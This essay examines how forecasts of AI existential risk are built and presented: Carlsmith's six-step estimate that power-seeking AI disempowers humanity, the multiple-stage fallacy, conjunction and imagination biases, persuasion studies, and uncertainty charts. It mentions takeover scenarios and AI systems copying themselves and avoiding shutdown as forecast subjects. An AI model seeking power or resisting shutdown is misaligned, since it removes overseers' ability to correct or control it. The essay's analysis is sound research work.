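| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
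| This grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to 5% and suggested adding a percentage point or two for disasters that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Earlier dates for advanced AI can't fully explain the change, because even raising the first step to 100% would bring the product to only 7.9%.

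Small changes to the probability of every step have a large combined effect. If six equal probabilities multiply to 5%, each is about 61%, and raising each to 68% doubles the result. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Carlsmith's mood and other factors also moved the central estimate between 1% and 10%.

The number of steps also matters. Three steps at 80% each give an overall probability of 51%, while six give 26%. Six steps at 90% give 53%, about the same as three at 80%. Most people would call both 80% and 90% "likely" and would struggle to say which was right for a given step, but using 90% instead of 80% for all six steps doubles the overall probability.

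### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this method can make almost anything look unlikely. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

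Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and attributes it to three mistakes. People don't adjust the probabilities of later steps enough to reflect that the earlier steps have happened. They forget that an event can happen without some of the steps. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so every added step lowers the product.

The first mistake can be large. Suppose that three steps all depend on whether AI is hard to control, and that there is an even chance that it is. Each step has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it isn't. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. But the true probability of all three is:

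0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

The correct conditional probabilities are 50%, 82% and 89%. If the first two steps have happened, AI is almost certainly hard to control, so the third step is very likely. To estimate this, a forecaster has to imagine being surprised by the first two steps and work out what else she would then believe, which is much harder than reacting to a real surprise.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied this criticism to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He pointed out that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50%, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own figures came to 77% with three steps and 69% with six. The extra steps lowered his answer by far less than the gap between him and Carlsmith,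 so most of their disagreement was about AI rather than the number of steps. Carlsmith's own three-step version (65%, 35% and 20%) also came to about 5%, although he had tried to keep the two versions consistent.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, so the dispute is about how well people estimate them. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough. But he says businesses routinely predict sales by estimating how many people will get through each stage of a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the total. Two examples are too few to show that a method usually fails. Trump's nomination doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast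 in August 2015 either, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do require many things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Shortening the list of steps would only hide how much the prediction assumes. But he accepted that he might have underestimated the connection between the fourth and fifth steps, since an AI system able to do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to do much worse.

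There has been one fairly direct test of whether the steps lower people's estimates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, for their probabilities on all six steps and on the whole argument. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their median for the whole argument was 1%, but the medians for the six steps multiply to only about 0.2%. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict. However, the product of the medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' products, and some people may have rounded a tiny risk up to 1%. The test also can't show which answer is closer to the truth.

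The steps were more useful for finding out where people disagreed. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three steps (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower ones for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Someone who saw only the overall estimates of 1% and 5% might have guessed that the superforecasters doubted AI would become powerful. The last step is also partly a question about values, since people can agree that AI systems will take over and disagree about how bad that would be. Carlsmith gave this as one reason not to defer to the superforecasters.

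### Many routes to the same disaster

A forecaster can also describe many routes to a disaster, any one of which would be enough. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses this form for one part of its argument, that AI could quickly outperform humans in science. It lists several advantages of AI, such as speed and mathematical ability, and presents each as sufficient on its own.

Soares thinks humanity needs many things to go right to survive. He illustrated this with a made-up chain in which humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. A forecaster can therefore look cautious while getting a 5% chance of catastrophe by dividing catastrophe into steps, or a 77.5% chance by dividing survival into steps. Carlsmith answered that humanity might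 survive without meeting all three conditions. For example, a competent research culture might solve a harder problem, and the 22.5% leaves such cases out. Yudkowsky makes the same objection to chains that lead to disaster.

Carlsmith had tried restating his own argument positively, as a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Restating a forecast this way can reveal a framing effect. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* found 95% confidence in safety much too high, although it is the same forecast as a 5% chance of disaster. But the restatement doesn't test the effect of multiplying the probabilities of several steps, because survival only requires one step to fail.

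*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a list of routes can exaggerate a risk just as a list of steps can understate it. If there are ten independent routes to disaster with a 2% chance each, the total chance of disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If the forecaster overestimates each one at 5%, the total is 40%. Few people could tell 2% from 5% for a kind of event that has never happened. Forecasters rarely do this calculation. They more often say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which gives readers no total to check.

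Describing several routes is still useful. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that a measure against one disaster can make another more likely. For example, restricting access to the most powerful models might keep them out of dangerous hands, but it could also concentrate power among a few people. A single percentage for "AI catastrophe" would hide that conflict from an official choosing a policy.

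### How people judge combinations and lists

People who don't multiply tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will happen, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries Yudkowsky. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, than take a simple 50% bet. They also underestimated the chance of drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, preferring the 50% bet even though the chance was 52%. The usual explanation, which the decision-making website Farnam Street quotes from Daniel Kahneman, is that people start from the probability of one step and adjust too little. These probabilities are easy to miscalculate. The website says that a plane with 2,000 parts, each 99% reliable, has an 86% chance of at least one failure,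 but that is the answer for parts that are 99.9% reliable. At 99%, the chance that every part works is about two in a billion.

A reader who sees six likely-sounding steps without the product of their probabilities will probably think the conclusion is more likely than the steps imply, even if the forecaster's probabilities for the individual steps are too low. Showing the product corrects the reader's overestimate but not any errors in the step probabilities.

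Amos Tversky and Kahneman found in 1983 that adding a detail can even make people think an event is more likely. They described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice, to 142 students and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, but that can't explain another experiment, in which 115 people at a forecasting conference, mostly professional analysts, each saw only one version of a question about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and gave 0.14% on average (a geometric mean).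 Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations, and gave 0.47%, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

The Linda result replicates, but its size depends on the conditions. Charness, Karni and Levin found in 2010 that 58% of people answering alone made the mistake. This fell to 33% when they paid people for the right answer, and to about 10% when they also let people discuss it in groups of three. Most people read AI scenarios alone and get nothing for being right. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry, suggests that readers who have learned about the conjunction fallacy may be too easily persuaded by a tiny probability that comes from multiplying many steps. That seems plausible, but the entry doesn't cite a test.

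People also underestimate whatever a list leaves out. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, and asked what share of failures each would cause. People who saw the full diagram assigned 8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a diagram without three main branches, including the ignition and starting systems. They should have assigned about 47% to "all other problems" to cover the missing branches, but they assigned only 14%. Professional mechanics made a similar mistake. Later researchers argued that ambiguity caused part of the effect, because people could assign a missing fault to one of the remaining branches.

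The percentage point or two that Carlsmith added for disasters outside the six steps may not be enough, because people tend to make such allowances too small. Carlsmith considered this but argued that almost any story of AI systems taking over would include most of the steps, whereas the car diagram had left out very common faults.

Listing more possibilities usually makes the whole category seem likelier. Tversky and Koehler, whose 1994 support theory includes this effect, asked 120 students how likely a death was to be from natural causes. The average answer was 58%, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. If the effect carries over to AI forecasts, people will give a higher probability to "AI takes control by hacking, by persuasion, by engineering a disease or in some other way" than to "AI takes control". The effect depends on the examples,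 though. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that listing unusual examples could make a category seem less likely, perhaps because people judged the whole category by those examples.

### Detailed stories of a takeover

Imagining or explaining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning, and each group then thought its candidate's victory more likely. In a 1977 study, Ross and colleagues gave people a psychiatric patient's history and asked them to explain how it might have led to a later event, such as suicide. The people who wrote an explanation thought the event more likely, even if they knew from the start that the event was hypothetical. Imagining can also change behaviour. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 47% of people who had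 imagined having cable television later subscribed, compared with 20% of people who had only heard about its benefits.

These experiments are old and mostly small, and large modern replications seem to be scarce. But Philip Tetlock found a similar effect among political experts. After working through detailed scenarios for a country's future, they gave the possible outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The effect was largest among the open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters.

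A takeover story combines several of these effects. Each event helps explain the next, as the invasion of Poland did, and the reader has to imagine all of it. Yet a story with 20 details, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 12% chance of being entirely right. Carlsmith had some of this doubt about his own argument, which he called "a very specific way things could go", although it is much less specific than a month-by-month scenario.

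Readers can also make too much of this arithmetic. AI could take over without following any published story, so showing that AI 2027 is very unlikely to happen exactly as written is little evidence against a takeover. The story is useful as an example of how one could happen. Readers go wrong when they conclude that the story is likely because it makes sense, without asking how many other futures would make just as much sense.

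A story can also lower readers' estimates if it is hard to imagine. In 1985 Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a made-up disease. Those who imagined familiar symptoms such as headaches thought they were more likely to catch it, but those who tried to imagine vague ones such as an inflamed liver thought they were less likely to. Soares's review includes a takeover in which tiny machines spread into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. Many readers would find that harder to imagine than hacked power stations and might lower their estimate for takeover as a whole. None of these experiments used an AI takeover, so it isn't clear whether a takeover story would raise or lower estimates. A good test would give some groups a familiar story, some a strange one and some no story, then ask every group how likely takeover is by any route.

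### Whether to publish a takeover probability

Some critics think these probabilities are too weak for governments to use at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. She can use the record of similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar has happened. She can use a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has one for AI. Or she can rely on her own judgment, which in their view only lets her avoid explaining the number. Similarly, titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we could count the deaths caused by today's AI and still learn little about the future systems people worry about.

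Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts and superforecasters had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Asking the public for odds instead of percentages changed their estimates far more than those months changed the participants' estimates.

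Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on ordinary questions can't show that someone is good at estimating tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who are both perfect, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which is better under a common scoring rule. They conclude that overestimating rare risks is undetectable in practice. This goes too far, because someone could test forecasters only on rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of a thousand unrelated events and none of them happens. If her forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so she is almost certainly overestimating. But passing this test on events like floods and coups wouldn't show much skill at forecasting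 an AI takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the word "optimist" for an estimate about a thousand times smaller. If people attach such different meanings to 15%, readers may learn little more from the number than they would from "I'm somewhat worried."

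The best reply is Lifland's point about timelines, that people can't avoid acting on some assumption. Suppose a programme costs $50 billion and cuts the chance of a takeover by a tenth, and a government values avoiding a takeover at $100 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if the chance is above 0.5%, so an official who rejects it on cost is assuming a lower chance. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgment themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and one reader replied that uncertainty applies to both sides.

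Describing a risk in words can also hide disagreement. Carlsmith gave numbers because "significant risk" would have made it harder for people to see where they disagreed with him. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response by Molly Hickman of Metaculus, adds that numbers let people track who forecasts AI progress well. This is a better argument for forecasting AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, than for forecasting extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

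However, needing an estimate doesn't make the available ones reliable. In the example, the threshold of 0.5% falls between the superforecasters' median and the experts' median, so the official would have to decide which group to believe. A policy that is worthwhile at both 0.1% and 10% avoids that problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking for such policies. They ask forecasters to explain clearly how they reached their numbers, not to stop publishing them. Carlsmith's report explains its reasoning at length, but many people who have heard of the 5% have probably never seen the range of 1% to 40%, which is in a footnote.

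## Whether AI forecasts change readers' beliefs

A few researchers have shown people AI forecasts or arguments about AI risk and measured whether their beliefs changed. Most people changed their minds only a little. But these researchers varied the content of the forecasts and arguments, not the presentation, so their results are only indirect evidence of how an equation or a chart would affect readers' beliefs.

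### Telling people when AI will take their jobs

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a survey experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing. Each group's text gave a different date for this, either 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated their worry about losing their job, and said how much they supported policies such as limits on automation.

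According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), earlier forecast dates generally did not increase readers' worry about job loss or their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a text and compared them with the control group, they found that reading a text raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

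Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than 2026, which was less than three years away. That is plausible, but they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. The result doesn't show that the 2060 text worried people more than the 2026 text did. If the four groups were about equal, each had 610 people, and the difference between any two would have a standard error of about 0.057 standard deviations. If the 2060 text raised worry by a hypothetical 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 text by a hypothetical 0.09, only the first effect would be significant, but the gap between them could easily be chance.

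With groups of 610, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. A large effect of the date is therefore unlikely, but a small one could have been missed. The pooled comparison had the same chance of detecting a slightly smaller difference, about 0.13 standard deviations, which may be why it showed an effect on concern when most of the separate comparisons did not.

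If moving a forecast by 34 years hardly affects people's policy views, adding an equation to it probably won't affect them much either. But if people dismissed the 2026 forecast because they didn't believe it, a chart or a model might have the most effect on forecasts like that, by making them harder to dismiss. Repeating Menon and Zhang's experiment with a plain and a technical version of each text could test this.

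The subject of a warning may matter more than its date. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death, can't relate existential risk to their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth, which makes scenarios like AI 2027 feel unrealistic. Comparing themes can't show which explanation is right. Mobilising people is also different from convincing them, since someone could accept a 10% chance of an AI takeover and still prefer to campaign about schools. Menon and Zhang's texts were about jobs, one of the two strongest themes, yet support for new policies did not rise.

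### Short readings and a public talk

Experts don't seem easier to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Each rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a randomly assigned reading of less than five minutes. The four readings were an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, about the difficulty of giving AI systems the right goals; an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a dramatic near future; Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies; and, for comparison, a Wired article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

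The experts' answers shifted slightly towards more concern, but chance could explain the shift. Only 87 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, which is several times larger than most of the effects psychologists have found for irrelevant neuroscience. Field's result is therefore evidence against large changes in belief, but provides little evidence about small ones.

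The experts' comments are more informative about charts. Field asked what they found most implausible or problematic about the reading, and one complained that the writer had extrapolated "naively from a graph/set of datapoints". Another compared an argument from orders of magnitude to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's use of Moore's law. These two readers rejected the forecast because of a trend that was presumably meant to make it look rigorous. Field had asked for objections, though, so the comments can't show how common that reaction was.

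A talk at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have changed people's beliefs more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience beforehand and afterwards. Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI could cause human extinction, then Kestin raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 29 raised their probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, six lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

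The median went from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose between seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median can jump a whole band when a few people near the middle move up. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The size of the change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
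|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their views more because more of what they heard was new to them, but the experts in Field's study don't fit this explanation neatly. About 63% of them knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Many therefore had plenty to learn about the case for AI risk, but a short text hardly changed their views. Perhaps five minutes was too little, or perhaps knowing a lot about machine learning makes people surer of their views even on questions they haven't studied.

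Kestin and Soares had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, 29 estimates rose and six fell, and Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 in favour of an upward shift. Chance is a poor explanation for this result, but, as they acknowledge, the shift could reflect the arguments, the speaker's manner or a wish to give the expected answer. People also became more confident in their estimates, and confidence rose most among those with little prior familiarity, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, but people would also feel more confident if a fluent speaker had merely impressed them.

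### Months of argument between forecasters

More time and better arguments may not move readers' beliefs much further. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, 169 specialists and superforecasters spent four months explaining their probabilities for threats such as AI and nuclear war, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group materially changed the other's views.

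Karger and colleagues point out that this would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence methodically, because each side should have learned something from the other. They think people more likely looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and felt freer to do so about distant events because nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

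A more charitable explanation is that many participants already knew the main arguments. Someone who took an argument into account years ago has no reason to change her probability when she hears it again. Later events did not settle the disagreement between the two groups either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

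The institute made a more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and asked them to find out together why they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant spent 31. These were the median chances of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*:

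| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the worried group and the sceptics shrank by a fifth in percentage points. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. This narrowing overstates the arguments' effect, because many participants said that something else had changed their minds.

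The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

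The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The worried group gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics mostly wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real AI systems. One of the best questions they found for testing their disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. Adding steps or equations to a theoretical argument is therefore unlikely to persuade this kind of sceptic, however rigorous it looks.

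The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so ordinary readers may be easier to persuade. People also resist changing their minds about topics other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

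### Forecasts retold by AI systems

The people in these studies read or heard the arguments directly, but many readers now get a long report as an AI-written summary, sometimes of a text that another AI system has already condensed. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied how a text changes as it passes through a chain of AI systems. They told an AI model to share the important parts of a text with the next AI agent, gave the output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 100 times. A final step rewrote the text for a human reader.

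The researchers tracked 26 details in one of the texts, a 195-word news article about renovating libraries. On average about nine survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" mostly disappeared. About half of the hedges were gone after a single step.

A forecast consists largely of the kinds of details that disappeared fastest. Without the percentages and the condition that AGI arrives before 2100, a summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecast would be reduced to something like "experts expect AGI around 2050".

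Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain. After 100 steps, nearly all of the difference in tone had gone, and all ten versions sounded moderately confident. AI summaries can therefore make claims sound less certain as well as more certain. For AI forecasts, this may be as bad as making every claim sound surer, because a careful forecast and a reckless one could reach readers in the same tone, without one of the few clues for telling them apart.

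Warnings may change most at the last step, when a model rewrites them for a human reader. Ghafouri and Ferrara had a model pass on anxious posts about changing jobs, and 96% of the posts still read as mainly anxious after 100 steps. After the model rewrote them for a human reader, only 27% still read as mainly anxious, and more than half read as hopeful. If the same happens to takeover stories, a single summary might make a warning sound reassuring.

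For each kind of text, about 200 people read either the original or the final, retold version. They rated the retold texts as more credible and polished but less balanced, and remembered fewer facts from them. The evidence changed along with the wording, so this isn't strictly a presentation effect. In one way it is worse, because readers found the texts more credible when they contained less of the evidence.

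The experiment exaggerates the effect on most readers, who probably see texts that have been summarized once or twice, not a hundred times. Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and none of their texts was an AI forecast. They also didn't compare the final versions with summaries by a human editor, so people may simply have liked short, tidy texts. Readers may also find a text credible without acting on it, as Menon and Zhang's results on policy suggest.

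### The missing experiment

None of these studies changed only the equations, charts or precision of an AI forecast while keeping its evidence the same. It would not be hard to run an experiment that shows each reader one of four versions of a forecast, with strong or weak evidence and a plain or technical presentation.

For example, a made-up forecast could say that AI systems will be able to do month-long software tasks by about 2029. In the strong version, the forecaster fitted a trend to 30 AI systems, and the method had predicted the performance of later systems well. In the weak version, the forecaster fitted the trend to four systems and didn't test the method on later ones. These differences don't depend on what readers find convincing. The plain texts would describe the forecast and its evidence in words. The technical texts would add the equation of the trend line, a chart and an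 exact month.

If the chart showed the data, readers would see 30 points in one version and four in the other, and could reasonably judge the evidence from that. The chart should therefore show only the fitted line, or the plain text should include the same data in a table. Adding three technical elements at once gives an effect the best chance of appearing. It would not show which element had worked, but researchers could test them separately later. They should also use several different forecasts.

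Readers would rate how rigorous the forecast is, give their own date for the same milestone, and say whether they would support some policy or change their plans. They would also answer a comprehension question.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. For a simple difference between two groups, the number of people needed in each is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the standardised effect size, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Eriksson's nonsense equation had an effect of about 0.2, and detecting an effect of that size would require about 390 people per group.

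That is enough to find out whether technical presentation makes forecasts seem more rigorous on average. Finding out whether it helps weak forecasts more than strong ones takes many more people. Suppose it raises ratings of the weak forecast by 0.25 standard deviations and ratings of the strong one by 0.05. The quantity of interest is the difference between those two effects, 0.2, which statisticians call an interaction. It combines the random error of four group averages instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4:

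| What the experiment should detect | People per version | Total for four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of technical presentation, 0.2 | About 195 | About 785 |
| Interaction of 0.2 | About 785 | About 3,140 |
| Interaction of 0.1 | About 3,140 | About 12,560 |

The comparison in the first row requires only 195 people per version because each side combines two versions. Menon and Zhang's sample would have been ample for that comparison but somewhat too small to detect an interaction of 0.2.

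Asking people for their own date before they read the forecast would let the experiment detect a change in dates with fewer people. If their first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first would roughly halve the number needed. Asking first wouldn't help as much with ratings of rigor, which people can't give before reading the forecast. Some people might also stick to their first date to be consistent, which researchers could check for by asking only a random half beforehand.

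Two more groups could read AI-written summaries of the technical versions, with one group reading a summary of the version with strong evidence and the other a summary of the version with weak evidence. If these two groups rated the forecasts as equally rigorous but readers of the full texts did not, the summaries would have left out the information readers needed to tell the forecasts apart.

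## Ways of presenting a forecast and the evidence for them

Forecasters can show uncertainty in many ways, and researchers have tested most of them on people reading about elections, weather, epidemics or climate. Some experiments test whether people read a display correctly, while others measure how much people trust it. The display that does best on one measure often does worse on the other.

### One forecast in four forms

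Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers by the end of 2027, a 50% chance by the end of 2031 and a 90% chance by the end of 2060. The shortest way to present this is a headline such as "AI to replace software engineers by 2031", but it omits the 50% chance that this happens later, possibly decades later.

The interval "2027 to 2060, with 80% probability" shows the spread but not how much more likely the early years are. A reader who pictures a bell curve between those dates would put the middle at 2044 and the chance by the end of 2031 at 17%, instead of the forecast's 50%.

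The forecaster could also use counts. Out of 100 possible futures, AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2027 in 10, from 2028 to 2031 in 40, from 2032 to 2060 in 40, and later or never in 10. Readers can see that the chance is about 10 percentage points a year from 2028 to 2031 and about 1.4 points a year from 2032 to 2060, but they still can't see where the numbers came from.

A table can show part of that. Suppose the median comes from a simple model in which AI has a time horizon of six hours at the start of 2027, needs one of 2,000 hours (a working year) to replace the engineers, and doubles its time horizon every seven months. That takes 8.4 doublings, or 59 months. Changing only the doubling time gives these dates:

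| Doubling time | Median date |
|---|---|
| 4 months | October 2029 |
| 7 months | November 2031 |
| 10 months | December 2033 |

The table shows how much the forecast depends on one assumption, but not the spread around each date. All three dates fall before 2034, so a reader who saw only the table could think the milestone was nearly certain by then. The forecaster's later dates come from possibilities that the model leaves out, such as progress stalling for decades.

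### Natural frequencies

Natural frequencies are whole-number counts that show how many members of a group fall into each part of it. They help most when people have to combine several probabilities. In the earlier example, a reader knows only that a forecast comes with a published model. In natural frequencies, 50 of 100 forecasts are well supported, and 30 of those 50 have a model. Of the other 50, 10 have one. So 30 of the 40 forecasts with a model are well supported.

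*Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved Bayesian reasoning problems when the information was given as natural frequencies (counts of cases), and 4% when it was given as probabilities. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42% succeeded with natural frequencies and 6% with probabilities, and a tree diagram raised these figures to 60% and 22%. Weber and colleagues found that many of the people who failed with natural frequencies had turned the counts back into probabilities before calculating, and so lost the format's advantage.

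A plain statement such as "50 out of 100 by 2031" requires no calculation, so these experiments provide little evidence on whether it works better than "50%". They are more relevant to conditional forecasts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 for AGI, which assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Stated as counts, the forecast is that AGI arrives before 2100 in roughly 80 of 100 futures, and by 2050 in 40 of those 80. Readers who see the counts are less likely to think that AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050.

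### Intervals and fan charts

Intervals are the usual way to show uncertainty in a forecast chart. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) examined 57 forecast graphics and found that 48 showed uncertainty, 29 of them with intervals. A fan chart nests several intervals, which usually widen with time.

When forecasts are shown as a band, people may assume they follow a bell curve even when they don't. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 440 Americans climate forecasts, either as bands or as separate lines, and asked which of several patterns matched the forecasts. When the forecasts were evenly spread, people who saw 22 lines were about 64 percentage points more likely to choose correctly than people who saw a 95% band with a 50% band inside it. Part of this advantage may come from the test, because one question also drew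 its answer options as lines. The advantage was less consistent in another question, which used dots for a single year. Bands also made people think the range of plausible outcomes was narrower.

The width of the band also affects readers' judgments. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people deciding whether to cut power before a windstorm were more cautious with a 95% band than with a 50% band. The participants seem to have checked whether the band crossed the danger line. Someone planning a four-year degree could read an AI forecast the same way, and worry or relax depending on which band the forecaster drew.

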